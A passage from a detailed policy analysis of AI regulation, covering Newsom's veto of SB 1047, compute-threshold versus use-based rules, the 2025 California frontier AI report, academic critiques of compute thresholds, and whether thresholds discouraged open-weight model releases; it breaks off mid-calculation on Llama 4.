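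Newsom was less accurate when he said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. Its duties fell on a model's developer and did not depend on how people used the model. A shop that used a covered model to answer refund questions would have had no duties under the bill, and the developer would have needed the same tests and audits whether or not the shop used its model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, points out that rules on functions are more likely to burden simple uses, because each use then has to be checked against them.

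The complaint applies better to a company that spent $150 million training a model that only forecasts the weather. The company would have had to write a safety protocol and pay for an audit as if the model might help someone build a weapon. An earlier version of the bill exempted developers who could rule out dangerous abilities, and Mowshowitz blames the bill's opponents for the removal of that exemption.

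### Evidence and innovation

Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which could mean a record of actual harm, measurements showing where dangerous abilities begin, or a forecast of how fast abilities will grow. Newsom himself had ruled out waiting for a record of catastrophic harm. If he meant measurements, his objection was fair, because nobody had shown that danger begins near 10^26 operations.

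Senator Scott Wiener answered in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it had no empirical basis. The experts' standing does not make up for the missing measurements. A better answer would have been that the bill's testing and record-keeping duties would have produced the information a state needs to see how capabilities are changing. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor argument against the testing duty, but a better one against the bill's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, because the ban assumed that developers could interpret the test results.

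On innovation, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but did not estimate what the bill would cost them. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he had already spoken of a possible "chilling effect" at a conference on 17 September. Bloomberg took him to mean an effect on AI development generally, while Crowley (2024), in *Will Silicon Valley's AI future shift?*, reported that he was talking about the open-source community.

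Mowshowitz looked for the bill's effect in share prices. On the day of those remarks, the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 per cent on Polymarket, a betting site, but he found no substantial movement in the shares of the large AI companies. He found none on the first trading day after the veto either, and concluded that the bill could not have had much effect on the industry. That conclusion is too strong. If the bill would have taken 4 per cent off the value of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised Nvidia's shares by about 1 per cent, which is easy to miss on an ordinary day. The test does make it unlikely that investors expected a disaster for large companies, but it is little evidence about start-ups or non-profit developers, which have no traded shares.

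Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that the veto left companies to judge for themselves what care a court might later require under negligence law.

### How the message can be consistent

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". A rule based on size can do both, because it can cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. On the most favourable reading, Newsom wanted duties to depend on risk, whatever a model's size.

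AB 2013, another bill he had just signed, fits this reading. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It has no minimum model size and, as Mowshowitz notes, does not mention open models. Newsom was evidently willing to impose duties on developers before anyone had used a model for a particular purpose.

Even so, a poorly targeted law may be better than none. A California governor cannot rewrite a bill, so Newsom could only sign this one or wait at least until the next session. If he had signed it, legislators could still have added smaller models later. Wiener said that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was time to change the text. The veto makes sense only if SB 1047 would have done more harm than the delay. Newsom argued that the bill would create false security and reduce innovation, but these were the two claims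 for which he gave the least evidence.

### The case for use-based regulation

High-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data all concern how people use a system, so Newsom seemed to be proposing use-based regulation without saying so. The argument for this approach starts from the fact that the damage a general-purpose model can do varies widely with what people connect it to and how much they rely on it.

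A hospital, for example, might rank emergency patients with a model far too small for any compute trigger, and a mistake could kill someone. The hospital already answers to health regulators. It also knows how its staff use the rankings and can compare them with what happened to the patients. The model's developer may have neither kind of information. A rule on hospitals would cover every model they use, so a developer could not escape it by training models more efficiently. It would also leave developers free to publish weights, which helps explain why Ng, Mensch and a16z favoured rules on applications.

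Regulators would also have more evidence. They can count wrong diagnoses or compare how often a hiring system rejects different groups of applicants, while SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes that had not happened. Mowshowitz rejects the approach but credits the journalist Timothy Lee with a relatively good version of the argument, based on the idea that safety is not a property of a model.

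The main drawback is that use-based rules apply to far more businesses. After the veto, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, noted that would-be state contractors in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. He thought extending such rules across the economy would be a serious mistake. Samuel Hammond, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, predicted that opponents would regret rejecting a bill confined to the most advanced models.

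Use-based rules have not been easy to pass either. A bill on AI discrimination failed in the same 2024 session after nearly 100 companies opposed it, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating company Bumble, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. AB 1018, on automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, stalled in September 2025. Johnson reports in *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* that the bill's author postponed it to allow further talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. But Newsom signed narrower measures in 2024, including rules on election deepfakes and on health providers that use AI to write to patients.

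### Misuse outside any regulated setting

A rule on hospitals works because the state knows where the hospitals are and can punish them. Someone who downloads a model to help attack a power grid has no licence to lose and will not register the use. The attack is already a crime, so a new rule against using AI for it would add little. Police may also not find the attacker until the damage is done.

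Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that people were already trying to commit the crimes the bill addressed, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the grid or build a chemical weapon. Mowshowitz argues that users can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose. If so, the developer is the last party the state can identify and regulate before the misuse begins.

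Supporters of use-based regulation can answer that the state should protect the targets. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and power companies can secure their networks. These measures help even if the attacker uses a foreign model or one below every compute threshold. This argument is fairly strong for biological weapons, which require materials that someone has to supply. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because the attacker may need only a computer and thousands of organisations would each have to fix their own systems.

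A state can regulate how hospitals use AI and also require developers to test the largest models. SB 1047 would not have prevented any of the narrower measures that Newsom signed. Regulation by compute and regulation by risk suit different harms, though he presented them as alternatives. The argument for use-based rules is good where there is an identifiable user to regulate, but it is not a reason to leave developers unregulated where there is no such user.

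### Lobbying and the question of motive

Newsom was open about the pressure on him, saying days before the veto that with a bill like this one it "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The newspaper reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Opponents also hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor, according to White and Korte in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

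Several members of Congress from Newsom's own party lobbied against the bill. In a 15 August letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), House Democrats said the bill focused on "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as deepfakes. Zoe Lofgren wrote to Newsom and urged state legislators to vote no. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, praised the veto within an hour and thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just criticised the bill for leaving out small models.

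Supporters of the bill also lobbied Newsom. More than 125 actors, musicians and other entertainment figures signed a letter urging him to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, and over 4,000 people called his office, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal by the bill's supporters. In a poll whose questions Ball helped to write, 62 per cent of respondents, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. So Newsom was not following public opinion, although Mowshowitz concedes that few voters had thought much about the issue.

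These records show who tried to influence Newsom, but not why he vetoed the bill. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that Newsom could not predict the bill's effects and may have thought a veto safer. Both explanations are inferences that fit the same facts.

Mowshowitz asks whether Newsom would have been more likely to sign a bill that also covered smaller models, and thinks the answer is obviously no. He concludes that the complaint about coverage was a pretext, and that the real reason was concern for innovation, successful lobbying, presidential ambition or some mixture of these. This is persuasive against the complaint taken literally, but Newsom may still have wanted a different kind of trigger. Nor was concern for innovation a hidden motive, since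 Newsom stated it in his veto message.

### The June 2025 expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom named Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as one of the leaders of a new effort to design guardrails for generative AI. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, thought it ironic to give the task to an outspoken opponent, and the bill's supporters pointed out that Li had her own AI start-up. Li answered that large technology companies also had an interest in the outcome and already had the most say in the discussion.

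The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and issued its final report that June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill, but they rejected one possible reading of Newsom's demand for evidence, that policymakers must wait for observed harm. They argued that policymakers can also rely on prediction and testing, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage.

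They also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The case for examining advanced models was stronger, but training compute had become a worse way to identify them because training was more efficient and models used more computation at run time.

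The authors compared four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example | When the value is known | The group's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | At any time | Generic versions generally undesirable |
| Cost-level | Training compute | Can be estimated before training | Should not be used alone |
| Model-level | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | After development | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
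| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the data, especially for open models |

Their default advice was to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt small businesses, and one that wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability could test for that ability.

Bommasani and colleagues saw much the same strengths in training compute as Heim and Koessler, and accepted the critics' point that better algorithms could soon make a threshold obsolete. They added that compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how a model spreads through the economy. If legislators used compute at all, it might work best as "an initial filter" to find developers who needed closer attention. Inside Global Tech's summary, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier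 Model Regulation* (2025), quoted their description of compute as the "most attractive option", but Bommasani and colleagues were comparing it only with other cost-level measures, such as dataset size and money spent.

Their position supports Newsom's view that size is not the same as risk, but it is an argument for adding a second test. SB 1047 had no second test, so a model that passed the bill's compute and cost thresholds faced the full duties at once.

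They were more critical of ordinary measures of company size, which ignore how the AI industry works. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic might count as small by number of employees. A headcount rule could also catch a large company in another industry that was only trying out AI. These objections do not rule out a better-designed test of company size.

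The group considered rules for particular applications and the governance of open and closed models outside its scope. It therefore did not develop the use-based approach that Newsom had seemed to want. It focused on public information about developers' safety practices, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and reporting harmful incidents.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) said built on the group's recommendations. The law again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a test of company revenue, and so leaves out the small specialised models he had worried about in 2024. He may have changed his mind after reading the report, but the simpler explanation is that he could accept a size-based trigger once the duties attached to it were much lighter.

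## Objections from universities and public-interest researchers

Academic critics of compute triggers argue that training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. They also argue that public-interest research would suffer from new legal duties, or from companies no longer publishing open models. Many critics make both objections, but the two suggest different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better-aimed rule would have to cover more small models, which are the ones universities and non-profit laboratories can afford to train.

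### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the scientific objection in the most detail. She argues that a count of operations does not measure risk, and that a fixed number would not be a sensible threshold even if it did. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her findings to policymakers.

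Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by test scores, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outscored Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's laboratory, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

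These comparisons count parameters, but the laws count operations, and a small model can use many operations if its developer trains it on enough text. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B and 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about as much text as the 70B version, so the 8B model used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It still did better than Falcon with about a fifth of the operations, but that gap is much smaller than the gap in parameters.

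Hooker attributes the trend to better methods. Developers remove duplicate and low-quality text, so a model learns as much from less data. They also train small models on the outputs of large ones and teach models to follow instructions and use tools. A new architecture could change the relationship between compute and ability altogether, as convolutional networks did for image recognition around 2012. Any threshold based on the old relationship would then be irrelevant.

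She also doubts that anyone can say which abilities appear at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, reliably forecast only how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers often derive these formulas from fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has risen predictably with compute, but many other abilities have risen erratically. She grants that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but those effects appear far below either threshold, so they do not explain why legislators chose these numbers.

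Under Biden's executive order, a developer could have avoided the lower compute threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly presenting more risk than its predecessors. A single threshold may also penalise multilingual models, which need more compute for each language they add.

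Hooker recommends that governments state which risks they have in mind, define exactly how to count operations, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Regulators would then examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on that index each year, so the threshold would move as the technology changed. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income.

A percentile threshold depends on which models the regulator ranks. Five per cent of the 100 most notable models is five, while 5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, would have been over 12,500 in 2023, when it hosted over 250,000. A developer also could not tell before training whether its model would fall within that 5 per cent, since that depends on what other developers release.

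### Computation after training

Hooker argued that a count of training compute misses gains made at inference, when the finished model is run, for example by letting it reason at length, picking the best of many answers or giving it documents to consult. Two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1, which reasons for longer before it answers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that such models challenge thresholds, and that training spread over many locations could complicate them further. He still considered a threshold adequate for what he saw as the modest aim of Biden's order, to get four leading companies to talk to the government about safety.

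Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computation at inference usually makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less in training. The increase is proportionally larger than the reduction, but users can limit the extra computation to the answers that need it.

A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. An Nvidia H100 chip that runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed and costs $2 an hour can do this for about 0.02 cents. Using a thousand times as much computation raises the cost to 20 cents an answer, and using a million times as much raises it to $200. At 20 cents an answer, a company that answers 100 million questions a day would pay $20 million a day. Somebody looking for one flaw in a power company's software could easily afford $200 for an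 answer. Extra computation at inference therefore undermines a training threshold most where a few answers can cause great harm, especially if the user can test each attempt, as with computer code.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways for developers to gain abilities that a training-compute threshold does not capture. Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

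Rules on inference would also create problems for researchers. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor or control inference and finds commercial technology in use for fifteen, but these mostly depend on a provider that handles the requests. They are less effective when a university runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and monitoring each request raises privacy questions that a report on a training run does not. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider inference when calculating thresholds, but for open-weight models that would mean guessing how much computation other people will use to run them.

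A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

### Where the two sides agree

Heim and Koessler answered Hooker within weeks, in the August 2024 version of their paper. They accept that she raises relevant challenges, but say she gives too little attention to what a threshold is for and misdescribes the existing rules. They argue that the order and the AI Act mostly use compute as a first filter, much as American environmental regulators use a contaminant's concentration to decide whether a site needs a full assessment.

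Their argument for a filter that works before training also counts against Hooker's risk index. The index would measure risk better than compute alone, but if it includes tests of the trained model, it can only serve as a second step after the filter.

Heim and Koessler expected that techniques applied after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. They noted that some of these techniques work better on larger models, so the ranking of models might stay the same even as all of them improve. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though small models sometimes beat larger ones. Hooker's leaderboard does not refute this, since it mostly shows new small models overtaking old large ones. The estimates by Pistillo and Villalobos are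 harder to reconcile with the prediction about skipped generations, at least for mathematics and code.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both want other measures alongside compute and both want thresholds to change. Heim and Koessler describe 10^26 as above the most advanced models of mid-2024 and 10^25 as roughly level with them. This justifies the thresholds by the unfamiliarity of models at that scale rather than by any measured danger. By that reasoning, the threshold should rise as the leading models use more compute, much as Hooker's percentile would.

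### Regulating data instead

Gupta and colleagues, a group at Berkeley that includes Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, call the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and would give more weight to data. In one of their examples, a model with 170 million parameters outlines objects in pictures better than one with 3 billion, scoring 81.7 against 73.4. Few defenders of thresholds would deny what this example shows, that a specialised model can beat a general one at the task it was built for.

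Another example is weaker. The authors report that in under a year image classifiers improved from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent accuracy while the computation fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. These totals are far too small for training and correspond to processing a single image. The example is good evidence that running these models came to require less computation, but not evidence about training compute.

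They argue for focusing on data because a model can use dangerous information only if it has been exposed to it. They suggest that an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Developers could therefore filter the data before training, and governments could extend existing laws on personal data, child abuse material and classified information. But filtering would not prevent two problems the authors acknowledge: a model can combine harmless facts into something sensitive, and users can supply new data after release.

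A data rule would also have no natural minimum size. A doctoral student who trains a small model on biological sequences might have to document and filter the data as a large company would. Gupta and colleagues warn against over-regulation and hope existing law will make new frameworks unnecessary, but a rule based on their diagnosis would be more likely to cover small laboratories than a threshold of 10^26 operations would.

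### The price of reaching a threshold

A rough calculation shows which researchers could trigger the duties themselves. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^23 operations take about 70,000 chip-hours. The table uses a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 300 chips | Time on 5,448 chips |
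|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $140,000 | 10 days | 13 hours |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 2.7 years | 54 days |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 27 years | 18 months |

The costs are twice those of Heim and Koessler, who assumed $1.80 an hour and whose totals imply that chips run at about 72 per cent of this peak speed. At the higher cost, SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would have been harder to reach than its $100 million minimum, whereas their estimate implies the opposite. Neither calculation includes the cost of staff or failed runs.

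Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, which was large for a university. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips of the same generation. Either could train a model using more than 10^23 operations. Only Isambard-AI could reach 10^25 in a reasonable time, and other researchers would lose access to it for nearly two months. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to an open-model project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The project's entire budget is roughly the cost of one training run at 10^26.

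Models from public-interest laboratories fit this pattern. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that began as a volunteer effort, trained the largest model in its Pythia series with about 2.2 × 10^22 operations. BLOOM, which over 1,200 researchers developed using a French public computer, took about 3.9 × 10^23. The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 2 32B model on about 6 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, less than an eighth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

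A few non-profit developers are directly exposed to the lighter European duties, for which the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide. Hardly any are exposed to the heavier European duties or to an American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Those who modify other people's models are also safe in practice, since using a third of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $18 million.

Falling prices will change this slowly. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a run of 10^25 operations will cost $1 million in about eight years, and a run of 10^26 operations will cost that much in about fifteen years.

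Far more researchers are affected indirectly, because they depend on models that companies publish. A researcher can send questions to a hosted model, but needs the weights to trace how it arrives at an answer or to test what happens when someone removes its safeguards. If companies stop publishing their largest models, most academics will be unable to study those models in this way, although no law applies to the academics themselves.

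### Requests to the European Union

Open-source groups raised concerns about both kinds of exposure in Brussels before the AI Act had a compute threshold. On 26 July 2023 EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, which publishes large datasets, issued a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Open Future said in its announcement (2023) that Parliament's proposed rules for foundation models had prompted the paper. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat open-source projects as commercial products, and that individual developers and non-profit researchers could not cope if it did.

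The paper supported its case for openness with the example of Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Its model was trained on a public LAION dataset, so a journalist could search the data and find pictures that encouraged this behaviour. If the dataset had been secret, she could have reported the bias but could not have identified its source.

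The groups asked for clear definitions of AI components, and for assurance that developing such components together and posting them publicly would not by itself trigger the Act's duties. They also asked for an AI Office that worked with open-source developers, a research exception that allowed limited testing in real conditions, and requirements for foundation models that took account of how each model was developed.

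The groups got much of what they asked for. The Act describes open-source components in its preamble and exempts those who publish most of them, other than general-purpose models, from duties towards companies that build on their work. It also exempts open general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold from some of the paperwork. The groups had asked for tiers in principle, though they had not proposed basing them on a compute count. They did not get relief for the largest open models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* stresses that developers of these models have no exemption from any obligation.

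Hugging Face, one of the signatories, later wrote in its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* that the obligations mostly concern documentation, disclosure, copyright and privacy, and that many of the necessary practices are already common among open-source developers. The fear that the Act would make non-profit development impractical has therefore held up less well than the groups' specific drafting points, several of which improved the law.

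### The letters about SB 1047

The argument about dependence dominated in California. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles and other University of California campuses signed a statement against SB 1047, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill. The governor later vetoed it.

Other opponents described how the bill would harm researchers. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that it would reduce access to the most advanced models, defeating its stated purpose of keeping innovation accessible to academics. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill banned no existing open model, but predicted that open releases near the leading edge would gradually be phased out. The coalition thought this would hurt safety research,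 including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Li and Ng also feared for open development.

Interpretability researchers can do a good deal with small models. EleutherAI built Pythia, a set of 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, for this purpose and published 154 intermediate versions of each. These will remain available even if larger releases are restricted. But researchers cannot use Pythia to study abilities that appear only in the largest models. The coalition's objection therefore holds for research on the most dangerous abilities, if the largest models would otherwise have been open.

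Academics were also divided. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* came from researchers, many of whom used open and closed models daily. They agreed that open weights help some kinds of research, but argued that AI developers should have to test their products before release, as developers of food, medicines and buildings often must.

Mozilla (2024) made the most specific requests, in a letter it sent with EleutherAI and Hugging Face on 8 August. The three organisations asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and a review of the duty to specify tests that would rule out harm, especially for derivative models. They compared that duty to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would type a ransom note. They also asked for regular updates to the threshold, in consultation with academics and open-source developers, and for a broader definition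 of open-source AI that includes models with some limits on use.

Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" that month and gave the open-source community a seat on the board that would approve changes to the threshold. They kept the duty of care over copies modified by strangers, so the amendments addressed the complaint about vagueness better than the one about responsibility for other people's actions. The veto then made all the requests moot.

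The letter also predicted that start-ups, researchers and universities would probably pass the threshold "in a short time". For universities this was wrong by a wide margin. At the recent rate, it would be fifteen years before a million-dollar run reached the threshold, and even then the bill's minimum cost would have exempted them.

Mozilla and its partners welcomed one part of the bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The veto also stopped CalCompute, but SB 53 set up a consortium in 2025 to plan it. Public computing is the only measure in either bill that could make universities less dependent on companies' model weights, but if it succeeds, it will also bring universities closer to the compute thresholds.

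### Research exemptions

Legislators have protected researchers by activity, by institution and by size. The AI Act does so by activity, exempting models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a product reaches the market. The joint paper's request succeeded only in part, because the second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the Act permits some of this testing under a separate procedure with safeguards.

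The European exemption applies less clearly to open science than to research that stays inside the laboratory. A university that posts weights for anyone to download may have placed a model on the market, even if it charges nothing. It can reply that the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but that argument is harder to make if a company sponsored the work or uses the model in a product.

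The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. An exemption based on the type of institution is easier to apply than a test of commercial purpose, but this one would not cover EleutherAI or the Allen Institute, which are not colleges.

SB 1047 had no general exemption for universities and relied on size thresholds instead. SB 53 does the same but adds a revenue test. Biden's order also had no academic exemption. Only companies had to report training, but any organisation had to report a computing cluster above a set limit. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 H100s to reach that limit, more than 300 times as many as Princeton's cluster has. For most researchers, a high threshold gives broader and more predictable protection than the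 written exemptions, because it covers non-profit groups and does not depend on whether they publish. None of these provisions helps researchers who need weights that a company has decided not to release.

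## Whether compute-triggered rules held back open-weight releases

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would stop publishing the weights of their most capable models. Developers have made enough release decisions since 2023 to test the prediction, but they seldom explain why they keep a model private.

### What a chilling effect would look like

A developer deterred by a compute trigger could cancel or delay a release, withhold it from one territory, use a stricter licence, or offer the model only through its own servers. The clearest evidence would be a developer citing the rule as its reason, but that claim would need checking, because the company might blame the rule to help get it repealed or to avoid admitting that its model was disappointing.

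Developers' behaviour is harder to fake than their statements. If a compute-triggered rule held back open-weight releases, it should have affected models above the threshold more than similar ones below it. A European rule should have affected releases in Europe first. Some developers might have stopped training just short of the threshold, as some taxpayers keep their income just below a higher tax band. Any change should also have come after the rule, or at least after developers could see it coming.

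A chilling effect would be less likely if developers released the weights of models above the threshold after the duties applied, on terms no stricter than before, if they withheld the weights of models the rule does not cover, or if they were already withholding the weights of their best models before the rule existed. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's weights in March 2023, seven months before Biden's order.

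A developer may also keep a model's weights private because a test required by law showed that the model would help someone attack a power grid. Supporters would say the law was working. Critics use "chilling effect" to mean the loss of harmless releases, so this case wouldn't count as one.

### The open-weight models above each threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Its estimates are fairly exact where the developer disclosed the model's size and training data, or the hardware. Otherwise, Epoch often estimates compute from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch also lists 22 models that it thinks are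 below 10^25 but could be above it.

The table matches these estimates with the models whose weights developers have published, by the year in which the weights appeared.

| Year | Open-weight models above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None listed | None listed |
| 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia), 1.8 × 10^25, estimate; Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 3.8 × 10^25, reported by Meta; Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25, rough estimate | None listed |
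| 2025 | Grok-2 (xAI), 3.0 × 10^25, estimate; possibly Mistral Large 3 | None listed |
| 2026, to October | Probably Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) and Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba), on the calculations below | No Chinese model |

The empty right-hand column is weak evidence that the rules held back open-weight releases, because few developers of any kind had trained a model that large by mid-2025. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3 and, speculatively, that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4.

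If developers were stopping short of the EU threshold, open-weight models should cluster just below it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose weights appeared in April 2026, seems to fit, as a later table from Epoch AI puts it at 9.7 × 10^24, only 3 per cent under. But Epoch labels that estimate "Likely", meaning accurate within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^26. The other leading open models in the table are much further below the threshold, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10^24. Developers who were only trying to stay under the threshold would have no reason to leave about half of the permitted computation unused.

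### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *LLMs breach a threshold* called it the first model to exceed the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and treated the lack of visible harm as a reason to doubt thresholds. It was not the first, even among open-weight models, because Nvidia had released Nemotron-4 340B a month earlier. But Llama was larger, and it was the first open-weight model that many users thought comparable to the best closed ones.

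Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave commercial reasons for the release. Meta does not rely on selling access to models for its income, and he did not want it to depend on a competitor's closed platform. In a passage quoted by Strange Loop Canon, he said he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year. Meta also loosened its licence, which for the first time let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models.

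No compute-triggered duty applied to Meta's Llama model on the day of its release. The model was below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, and SB 1047 was still a bill. The EU had published the AI Act eleven days earlier, but its duties for models would not apply for another year. Meta knew that those duties would reach Llama. Its decision to release the model is therefore good evidence that the prospect of European duties was not enough to stop a large open release, but it doesn't show what Meta would have done if the duties had already been in force.

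### The models Meta kept out of the European Union

Meta did withhold other models from Europe, and it blamed regulation. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama, which could process images as well as text, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta said the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act, because it did not know how to comply while training models on European users' data. A month earlier, the Irish privacy regulator had asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, which has almost the same privacy law, because it found the regulator there more predictable.

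Meta put the decision into effect that September in the licence for Llama 3.2, which gave no rights over the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies built with them. The licence for Llama 4 repeated the exclusion in April 2025. By then Meta was releasing only multimodal models, so European developers lost access to the whole new generation.

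The sizes of these models do not fit the compute explanation. Meta had built the smaller of the two Llama 3.2 vision models on a text model that took about 7 × 10^23 operations. Both models in the Llama 4 release use 17 billion parameters on each token. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the standard estimate gives:

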